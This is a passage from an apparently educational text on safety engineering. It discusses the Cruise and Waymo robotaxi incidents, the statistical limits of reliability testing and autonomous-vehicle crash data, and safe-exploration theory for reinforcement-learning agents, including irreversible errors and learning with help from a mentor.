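| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. If it had stayed there, it would not have dragged her. It might have dragged her for up to 100 feet without the wheel slip.

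The technical analysis found no hardware or software fault. The car cleared the lane, as its designers had intended it to do after a side collision. A side camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them as part of a person. The analysts acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not have driven on without investigating.

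According to the recall document filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the defect may make a Cruise car pull over when it should remain stationary. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the new software would keep them stationary in similar cases.

### The Waymo cars that waited

Two years later, cars that remained stopped caused trouble in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, however, a car sends a request to a remote worker and waits for confirmation before proceeding.

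From about 5 pm, so many requests came in that answers took longer than usual. A moderate overload is enough to cause long waits. Suppose remote workers can answer 30 requests a minute and a blackout raises the number coming in from 20 a minute to 40. The queue grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour it contains 300 cars, and the next car to join waits ten minutes.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo added that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an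 account of a public hearing in March 2026.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. A Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters had to move another Waymo on their way to the substation fire that had caused the blackout, and a third blocked a crew heading to a different fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout, and that its records probably miss many incidents. The ambulance delay is nevertheless specific and well documented, and a delay that long can be fatal.

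Other drivers can usually get round a single car stopped at a junction, but dozens of stopped cars can block one another as well as everybody else. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Koopman as saying, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." A stop that is safe for one car may therefore be unsafe for a fleet whose cars all stop for the same reason.

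Requiring permission from remote staff before a stopped car moves again is a good rule after a collision but a poor one at a dark signal. Koopman argues that the Cruise car in San Francisco should have needed permission. Moving a car that has just hit someone may crush a person underneath, and such collisions are rare enough for staff to deal with each one. Waymo's cars in the same city did need permission at dark signals, and waiting for it blocked the streets. A car at a dark signal can usually see whether the way is clear, and a blackout produces requests from the whole fleet at once.

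Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer of them. These measures reduce the load on remote staff but don't determine what a car should do if it gets no answer.

Further mass stoppages followed in 2026. On 31 March, more than 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped at about the same time in Wuhan. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), which cites the city's traffic police, reports that some passengers remained inside for up to 90 minutes. Some could not open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. On 4 July, Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). A car with a flat battery can't move out of the way of an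 ambulance.

### Choosing a safe state and getting there

These cases suggest that designers should choose the safe state for each situation. After a collision, a car should usually stay where it is. After a sensor failure on a motorway, it should try to reach the shoulder, and on a level crossing it should keep moving until it is clear of the tracks.

The car has to recognise which situation it is in, and this is difficult. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that a machine-learning detector that checks whether a system is still within its operating domain will itself make errors. The Cruise car responded wrongly because its software misclassified the collision.

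A designer can allow for such errors by weighing the harm each mistake would do. Let q be the probability that someone is under the car, H the harm done by driving on if someone is there, and h the harm done by blocking the lane while a person checks. Staying put is better if

q × H > h

If H is 1,000 times h, the car should stay whenever q is above 0.1%. The software should therefore move the car only if it can almost rule out a person underneath, and it does not need to detect one to keep the car still. However, h grows with time, especially if an ambulance is waiting behind, so somebody has to check promptly while the car stays put.

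A system also has options besides stopping and carrying on. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies recommend that it slow down and move closer, which may let its cameras recognise the object.

The means of reaching the safe state must also be independent of whatever has failed. The stored air on each railway carriage meets this requirement because it still works when the pipe has burst. Remote assistance may not, because a power cut can disable both the traffic lights and the mobile network. Smith notes that in such a case Waymo's cars could not have received any help. Remote assistance also doesn't count as an independent backup if it can serve only a few cars at a time and the failure affects hundreds.

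Designers should treat the shutdown manoeuvre as an action that can do irreversible harm. Cruise's designers assumed that pulling over was safe, much as a safety filter relies on its backup action being safe. The car should have had to pass a check before pulling over, such as whether it could account for a pedestrian it had been tracking moments earlier.

### The case for a simple stop

Critics of this approach can reply that a simple default stop is easier to verify than a more complex response. If the only emergency response is to cut the power and brake, engineers can test it at every speed and on every surface, and can build it from a few parts independent of the main computer. If the response depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, engineers have 1,024 combinations to check, and the software may misjudge any of the ten. The Cruise crash supports this reply, since the more elaborate response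 caused the additional harm and the company's remedy was to make the car stay still.

But such tests verify only that the car stops, which Waymo's cars did reliably. Its safety after stopping depends on the road, the traffic and how many other cars have stopped, and a simpler controller makes none of these easier to predict.

Railways can rely on a simple stop because they control what happens around the stopped train. Road authorities and operators can gain some of that control by keeping driverless cars off roads where a stopped car would be in danger, limiting how many operate in one district, and giving firefighters a quick way to move them. San Francisco's transport agency has asked state regulators to require operators to have emergency plans and test them with local agencies, and to increase the requirements as fleets grow.

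If a simple stop is too dangerous, a designer can add a more complex manoeuvre and keep the simple stop as a last resort. The car must be able to abandon the manoeuvre immediately when something unexpected happens. The Cruise car's wheel first spun against the pedestrian's body 3.8 seconds after the impact, but the car took another five seconds to stop. The degraded mode that ended the manoeuvre was supposed to trigger an "immediate stop", but it slowed the car gradually.

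## What testing can show before the first failure

Engineers can check a car's emergency stop by triggering it thousands of times on a test track, where a failure does little harm and shows them what to fix. They cannot check "the car never kills anyone" in the same way, because however many trips the car completes without a death, the next trip could still cause one. Testing can at best support the claim that such deaths are rare, and the rarer they have to be, the longer the test must run.

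### How small risks accumulate

Suppose an agent has a probability p of making an irreparable error in each action, and its errors are independent. The probability of at least one error in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each action and takes 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. To keep that chance below 1% over the same number of actions, the chance of failure per action must be at most about one in a million.

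This result depends on errors being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the agent has a design fault that makes every action fail. The probability of at least one error is then 1 in 10,000, however many actions the agent takes.

Large fleets accumulate risk in the same way. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system failing at exactly this rate has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

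### The rule of three

If a system completes n independent trials without failing, p could still be above zero. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the *rule of three*, if an agent completes 10,000 actions without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate per action is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the agent would have a 95% chance of making at least one error in its next 10,000 actions.

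To support a rate of one failure per billion hours, a system must run for about 3 billion hours, or some 342,000 years, without failing. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 342 years. If one of them failed during the test, the total required would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

### The classic calculations

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few to estimate the rate well.

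Fixing faults during the test does not solve the problem. Engineers can plot how the failure rate falls as they fix each bug, then extrapolate. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli's curve reached the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures and leaves those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. They add that a fix may introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program.

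Testing is more practical for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A flight controller, however, handles ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much a test should change the beliefs of someone who already has an opinion about the system. They describe that opinion with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

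((b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

With a = 1 and b = 0, which represents complete ignorance, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has even odds of surviving another 1,000. With a = 1 and b = 1,000,000, the observer starts out believing the system has even odds of lasting 1,000,000 hours. A 1,000-hour test without failure raises this figure to 1,001,000 hours. The observer held nearly all of that final confidence before the test, so something other than the test must justify it.

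In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

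Derek Jones, who works on evidence-based software engineering, objected that the 400-year figure depends on assuming a fleet of 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show *before* mass operation. Aviation regulators can see afterwards that most airliners have had few accidents, but when they certify a new type, they have to judge whether it will be one of the exceptions.

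### What robotaxis have logged by 2026

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo compares the cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

Independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, but robotaxi operators had to report even trivial contact. To allow a fair comparison, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They then calculated crash rates only for Waymo, because other operators publish little or no mileage. The rates, given in TechSpot's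 *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), cover about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024.

| Type of crash | Source | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police | IIHS | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 |

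The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers is strong. These crashes are common enough to count, and two different methods both find a large reduction. The size of the reduction is less certain. *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) reports that the IIHS study found 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more crashes in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco results could both be right, because they count different crashes and Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

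The evidence on deaths is thinner. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo's published rates combine deaths with serious injuries. Its cars had about three crashes involving either in 271.3 million miles, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. We would expect about three deaths over that distance at the human rate Kalra and Paddock use. Even a record with no deaths would give an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, which only matches the human average. A single death would raise the bound to about 1.7. The human rate also covers motorways and motorcycles, so it is a rough benchmark for robotaxis on city streets.

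The reduction in serious injuries makes a low death rate likely, provided that the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is similar in crashes of robotaxis and human-driven cars. This assumption would fail if a software fault caused few crashes but most of them were fatal.

Waymo could collect this evidence only by driving among the public. Strigini points out that early deployment raises an ethical question about transferring risk between present and future users. An operator can limit that risk by expanding in small steps. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior knowledge of the system's reliability, a fleet with a million failure-free miles has a 9% chance of a failure in the next 100,000 miles but a 50% chance in the next million. Gradual expansion is reasonable only if society can bear the first failure.

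### Near misses

Developers can learn from near misses, dangerous events that end without harm, because these are usually far more common than accidents. If a fleet has one fatal crash per 100 million miles and 1,000 near misses for every fatal crash, it has a near miss every 100,000 miles on average, and engineers can measure that rate quickly.

This calculation assumes that near misses have the same causes as accidents and that engineers know the ratio of near misses to accidents. Both assumptions can fail for a new kind of driver. A person who narrowly avoids a cyclist has often seen the cyclist late and braked hard. A car whose software never detects the cyclist does not brake, so if it narrowly avoids a collision, a recorder that looks for hard braking does not register it.

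Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, describes another kind of near miss that a car may fail to detect. Suppose the car must stay two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian jumps out of its way. The car records that it kept its distance, although it would have come closer than two metres if the pedestrian had stood still. Dietterich proposes using causal models to find such cases, but this is still a research idea.

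Near misses are useful even when nobody knows the ratio, because each one can reveal a specific fault before it hurts anyone. Waymo's school-bus violations alerted regulators to one such fault without a reported collision. Developers also look for anomalies, such as objects unlike anything in the training data, but their detectors are imperfect. In one of Dietterich's experiments, the internal features of a network trained on six classes of image placed many images from four new classes among the familiar ones, so a detector that relied on those features would have missed them.

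### Simulation

A simulator can produce dangerous situations far more often than real roads do. Engineers then correct for the exaggeration. If P(s) is the real probability of a situation s and Q(s) its probability in the simulator, each simulated crash counts with the weight

P(s) ÷ Q(s)

Suppose a child runs out from behind a van on one trip in a million, and a simulator includes this in half of its runs. In 10,000 runs, the car hits the child 100 times. Each crash has a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.000002, so the estimated risk is

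100 × 0.000002 ÷ 10,000 = 2 in 100 million trips

On real roads, such a crash would happen once every 50 million trips on average. Dietterich reports a similar gain for a system that detects runways. A targeted search placed 57% of its samples in regions where the system failed, compared with 0.6% for random sampling.

The estimate depends on P. If children run out ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the real risk is ten times the estimate. The simulated car and child must also behave like real ones, and the simulator must include every important type of failure, because the estimate leaves out crashes caused by anything nobody thought to simulate.

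In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the test equipment, including the *oracle*, which judges whether each result is correct. If the oracle accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, it will accept it every time, even over a billion tests.

### Proof and past experience

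A proof can cover infinitely many executions, which no test can do. But it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, so relying on it means assuming that the description matches the real machine in every way that matters to safety. An engineer may prove that the junction controller never commands two green lights, but both lights can turn green if an installer has crossed the wires. Littlewood and Strigini also warned of errors in the proofs themselves, and complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

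Proof has a further advantage when even one failure is unacceptable. Littlewood and Strigini argue that evidence that a program has no faults supports a *probability of perfection*, not a particular failure rate. Suppose engineers have good reason to be 99% confident that a small shutdown program has no faults. The probability that a software fault will make it fail is then at most 1%, however long it runs. A low but non-zero failure rate gives no such limit, because the risk accumulates as the program runs.

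Engineers may also trust a system because its makers have built good ones before. If a development method has produced n successes in n attempts, and we start with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next attempt succeeds at

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten systems have met their targets, the calculated chance that the next one misses is about 8%. The calculation assumes that the new system resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no accepted way to measure similarity for software.

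Redundant designs also need evidence that their components fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To confirm independence in a very reliable system, testers would have to watch for shared failures, possibly for over a thousand years.

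Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that even the combined evidence fell well short of the strictest requirements. They suggested openly accepting a less demanding target, as a social decision about risk, if a system is worth deploying anyway.

### When the system or its surroundings change

All these methods assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same after the test, or that engineers know how any changes affect safety. The National Academies make a similar point about safety cases, which depend on operating conditions being like those the designers considered. Strigini accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculations useful, because a claim that the evidence cannot support under ideal conditions is even weaker under real ones.

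Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on mapped urban roads, so their record is weak evidence about other roads. Even on familiar streets, millions of miles with working traffic lights did not prepare the fleet for San Francisco's blackout.

The cars' software also changes. If only a tenth of the 271.3 million miles were driven on the current version, and those miles included no deaths, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human average. Miles driven on earlier versions are still relevant evidence if the changes had small effects. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks the continuity that engineers rely on in physical structures. A slightly thicker beam is only slightly stronger, whereas changing one line of code can alter a program's response to many inputs. A system that keeps learning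 during operation has this problem continually, because each update may change the behaviour that engineers tested.

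## Learning when some mistakes cannot be repaired

A system that learns by trial and error finds out what an action does by taking it. In *reinforcement learning*, the main method of this kind, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it did. Over many steps it learns to favour the actions that lead to higher rewards. This suits a chess program, which can lose a million games without doing any harm. A car that learned this way in traffic might also improve after each crash, but it could not undo the injuries and deaths it had caused.

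### What regret leaves out

Theorists usually judge a learner by its *regret*, which is how much worse it does than a reference policy over a given period. If the reference policy earns r₁\*, r₂\*, … and the learner earns r₁, r₂, …, the regret after T steps is

R(T) = (r₁\* + … + r_T\*) − (r₁ + … + r_T)

A typical guarantee is that R(T) grows no faster than the square root of T, so the average regret per step, R(T) ÷ T, shrinks towards zero. Theorists call such a learner a "no-regret" algorithm.

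Suppose that each crash costs 1, nothing else costs anything, and the reference policy never crashes. A learner whose regret equals the square root of T has this record:

| Steps | Crashes so far | Crashes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Average regret approaches zero, but the number of crashes grows without limit. Vanishing average regret is a liveness property, like a target for the long-run failure rate, so no finite number of crashes can violate it.

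The guarantee makes sense if later success can offset any error. Theorists build this assumption into their models in several ways:

- Someone resets the agent to its starting state after each attempt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can always leave a bad one. Such an environment is called *ergodic*.
- The comparison starts from wherever the agent is now. The reference policy has to act in the states that the agent's own errors led to.

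*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes an ergodic environment as one in which an agent can eventually recover from any mistake. The paper points out that most physical systems are not ergodic. For example, a robot helicopter learning to fly cannot recover by itself after a crash.

### Heaven or Hell

Without some such assumption, no learner can guarantee a good result. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading permanently to a state with high reward and the other permanently to a state with low reward. The agent cannot tell from anything it observes beforehand which action is which.

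If the rewards are 1 and 0, an agent that chooses wrongly has a regret of 9,999 after 10,000 steps. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected regret of about half the number of steps, so its expected regret per step never shrinks. Either agent can learn which action is bad only by taking one of them, and it cannot reverse that choice.

The third assumption in the list hides this failure because every policy earns 0 in Hell. An agent that has fallen in therefore does as well as any policy could from there, and its regret is zero from the second step onwards.

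An agent therefore needs something besides its own trials, either prior knowledge of what is dangerous or help from someone who has it.

### Why an agent that tries everything comes to grief

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied a weaker goal than low regret, called strong asymptotic optimality. An agent meets this standard if, in every environment with computable probabilities, the value of its policy eventually approaches the best value still available from its current situation. Even an agent stuck in a trap can meet it, because the comparison includes only what the agent can still achieve.

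They proved that for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that after some time it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself with even a small fixed probability.

The theorem assumes that the agent's guarantee must cover every computable environment, so the agent cannot rule any out in advance. It also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum.

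To see how the proof works, suppose an agent regularly passes a red button, has pressed it five times, and never presses it again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth press, then gives the maximum reward forever. That environment is consistent with everything the agent has seen, and the agent's guarantee covers it. Since the agent's present rewards are below the maximum, never pressing again would leave it permanently worse off there than it could be, which would violate the guarantee. It must therefore press the button again and, by the same reasoning, keep doing so forever. The argument works for any computable sequence of actions in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

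If each attempt at one of those sequences has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and its chance of survival approaches zero as the attempts continue.

A designer can avoid this conclusion by giving up the guarantee, which practical systems lack anyway. The theorem also does not specify when the agent will be destroyed. It shows that the modest-sounding goal of being "eventually optimal everywhere" is the wrong one for an agent that can be destroyed.

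An agent that weighs the likely gain from exploring against the reward it would give up can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of ½, while another gives 0 until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 afterwards. The agent starts with a 25% belief that the second action gives 1 immediately, so trying it is worthwhile. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance that the action will ever give a reward at about 1 in 103, and further attempts are no longer worth the lost reward. The agent may miss the higher reward forever, which is why it is not asymptotically optimal. Leaving a question untested can still be sensible, as when one of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough and never tried it.

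### Survival as a product

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a *mentor*, a supervisor it can ask what to do. Mentee asks more often when it expects to learn more from the answer. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less often. However, it has to maintain beliefs about all computable environments, which no real computer can do exactly.

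Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without such beliefs. In their model, an agent faces a situation xₜ at each step t and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. Let μₜ be the probability that the agent's action avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe here is an error of any size that later good performance cannot repair. The chance of avoiding one for all T steps is

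μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

and the agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. In a sum of rewards, a good step can make up for a bad one. In this product no factor exceeds 1, so nothing the agent does later can raise its chance of survival again.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the *total* regret to approach zero as T grows, whereas ordinary theory requires this only of the average regret. They also require the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks for help must approach zero. The agent never observes μₜ, because it sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

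The agent can learn without trying dangerous actions because it can transfer the mentor's answers to similar situations. If the mentor's action in situation x′ is used in situation x instead of the mentor's action for x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call this *local generalization*. Suppose a doctor has told an agent what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and L is 0.05 per millimetre. Following the same advice for a 3.1 mm spot then adds at most half a percentage point of risk.

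The assumption fails if the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues, who use the X-ray example in the 2025 paper, reply that a good description of the situations would then place these two spots far apart. This leaves much of the responsibility with whoever chooses the description.

### A mentor is not always enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that, even with a perfect mentor and local generalization, an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. A regret near 1 means that the agent almost certainly fails where the mentor would certainly survive.

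Their construction divides the possible situations, numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and a question about one section reveals nothing about the rest. For example, suppose an agent with L = 1 takes a million steps, asks 1,000 questions and faces 10,000 sections:

1. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, and in these the agent can only guess. It chooses wrongly on about 450,000 steps.
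2. A wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average.
3. The expected number of catastrophes, if the agent could carry on after each one, is 450,000 ÷ 40,000, or about 11.
4. Its chance of avoiding all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections matters. With a million, local generalization would limit the risk from each wrong action to 1 in 2 million, so even an agent that was wrong every time would have about a 61% chance of surviving.

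The positive result excludes such patchwork environments by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations where every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation matches some policy in the class. The class of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres" has VC dimension 1, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer. In the patchwork environment, the dimension grows with the number of sections.

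A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations do not concentrate on a few carefully chosen points. If an adversary can choose them freely, the theorem requires the *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure, to be finite.

Under these conditions, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers.
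2. At each step it picks a policy, with higher weights more likely, and looks up the action that policy recommends.
3. It searches for a similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If there is none within a set distance, it asks.
4. Otherwise it takes the action. It also asks at random now and then, to keep the weights up to date.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how much risk each one can add. The total risk is at most the product of these two limits. With one-dimensional situations, L = 1 and the settings in the 2025 paper, the agent makes roughly 32 mistakes in a million steps. Each adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the total is at most about 3%. Over 100 million steps, it makes about 100 mistakes, but each adds at most 0.0001, so the total is at most about 1%. The limit is lower for the longer run because the agent sets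 a smaller distance when it has more steps ahead. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

### Environments that the agent can change for good

In the 2024 model, avoiding catastrophe is the agent's only goal. The 2025 paper adds ordinary rewards and lets each action affect which states come next, possibly forever. There are no resets, and the number of possible states is infinite. Regret now compares the agent's rewards with those of a mentor who starts in the same state and acts independently. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent lands in Hell, the agent's regret includes the difference in their rewards at every step.

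Plaut and colleagues proved that the same algorithm works here. An error that sends the agent to a worse state can cost it at most one unit of reward on each remaining step, or about T in total. Its regret is therefore at most about T times the regret from the catastrophe model, which shrinks in proportion to T to the power −1/(2n + 2). Here n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Multiplying by T gives

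T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

and the number of questions grows with the same exponent. It is below 1 for every n, so both averages approach zero. How fast they do so depends heavily on n:

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Share of a million steps spent asking | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

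The table again leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows how the bound scales but does not predict a particular agent's behaviour. The 2024 paper had a larger exponent for questions, (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), which would give 10% instead of 3% in the first row.

The numbers grow so fast because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of situations, and a space with more dimensions takes far more points to cover. A camera image has thousands of dimensions or more, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for an agent that treats raw images as its situations. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that recorded examples could reduce how often the agent has to ask the mentor. The theorem does show that an agent can, in principle, earn high reward and become self-sufficient even when some errors are irreversible, which Heaven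 or Hell had put in doubt.

### When the mentor errs, answers late or is never asked

All these guarantees measure the agent against its mentor. A mentor who makes a fatal error once in a million steps on average has only a 37% chance of getting through a million steps, and an agent that does equally well has no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell respond that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. Mediocre mentors are less of a problem than dangerous ones. Plaut and colleagues cite work by Kosoy showing that, in environments with finitely many states, an agent can eventually outdo a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

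The models also assume that the answer arrives before the agent has to act. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 60 metres while a remote worker thinks for three seconds. If it then needs 43 metres to stop, it has to ask at least 103 metres before the obstacle. Asking is therefore safe only when the agent has time to wait for the answer. Many agents may also face unfamiliar situations at once, as they did when San Francisco's blackout overloaded Waymo's remote staff.

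A mentor may behave safely without being able to judge what is safe. Cohen and colleagues argue that in a complex environment, a human may never take some very dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed it. This is a reason for an agent to ask its mentor "what would you do?" rather than "may I do this?". However, an agent that only follows demonstrations cannot discover a better action that no mentor would take.

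The most serious difficulty is that the agent may not notice when it should ask for advice. The algorithm needs exact distances between situations, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has such a detector, and in Dietterich's experiment with images, the network failed to flag many examples of new classes as unfamiliar. Suppose an agent meets 10,000 unfamiliar situations, its detector misses 1% of them, and acting without advice has a 5% chance of being catastrophic in each missed case. The agent then has a 0.6% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them, however good the mentor is.

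### Staying where return is possible

Some researchers try to make the agent's own exploration safe. Moldovan and Abbeel require its policy to be δ-safe, meaning that if someone recalls the agent at a random time, a return policy exists that brings it back to its home state with probability at least δ. A novice helicopter pilot does something similar by staying low enough to land safely whenever the engine is cut.

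Safety in this sense is a property of a whole policy, not of a single state or action. Suppose a rover has a 10% chance of getting stuck each time it crosses a patch of sand, and δ is 80%. One trip out and back succeeds with probability 81%, which is acceptable, but two such trips succeed with probability 66%, which is not.

The existence of a way back is also not enough, because the rover may fail to find it. One of their counterexamples is like a crater with a single exit, which is equally likely to be on the north or the south side. Trying the wrong side strands the rover, so it has only a 50% chance of getting out, even if it is certain that an exit exists.

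Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the requirement with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly, but this also rules out some safe exploration. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) takes a related approach, in which the agent starts from states known to be safe and moves outwards to similar ones, provided that it can still return.

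An agent can also learn how to return to where it started. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train one policy to do a task and a second, the reset policy, to undo it. Before each action, the reset policy estimates its chance of getting back if the agent takes that action, and it takes over if the estimate is below a threshold. This resembles a safety filter that the agent learns during training. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without lengthening the training. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, the method reached the same reward as standard training with half as many manual resets.

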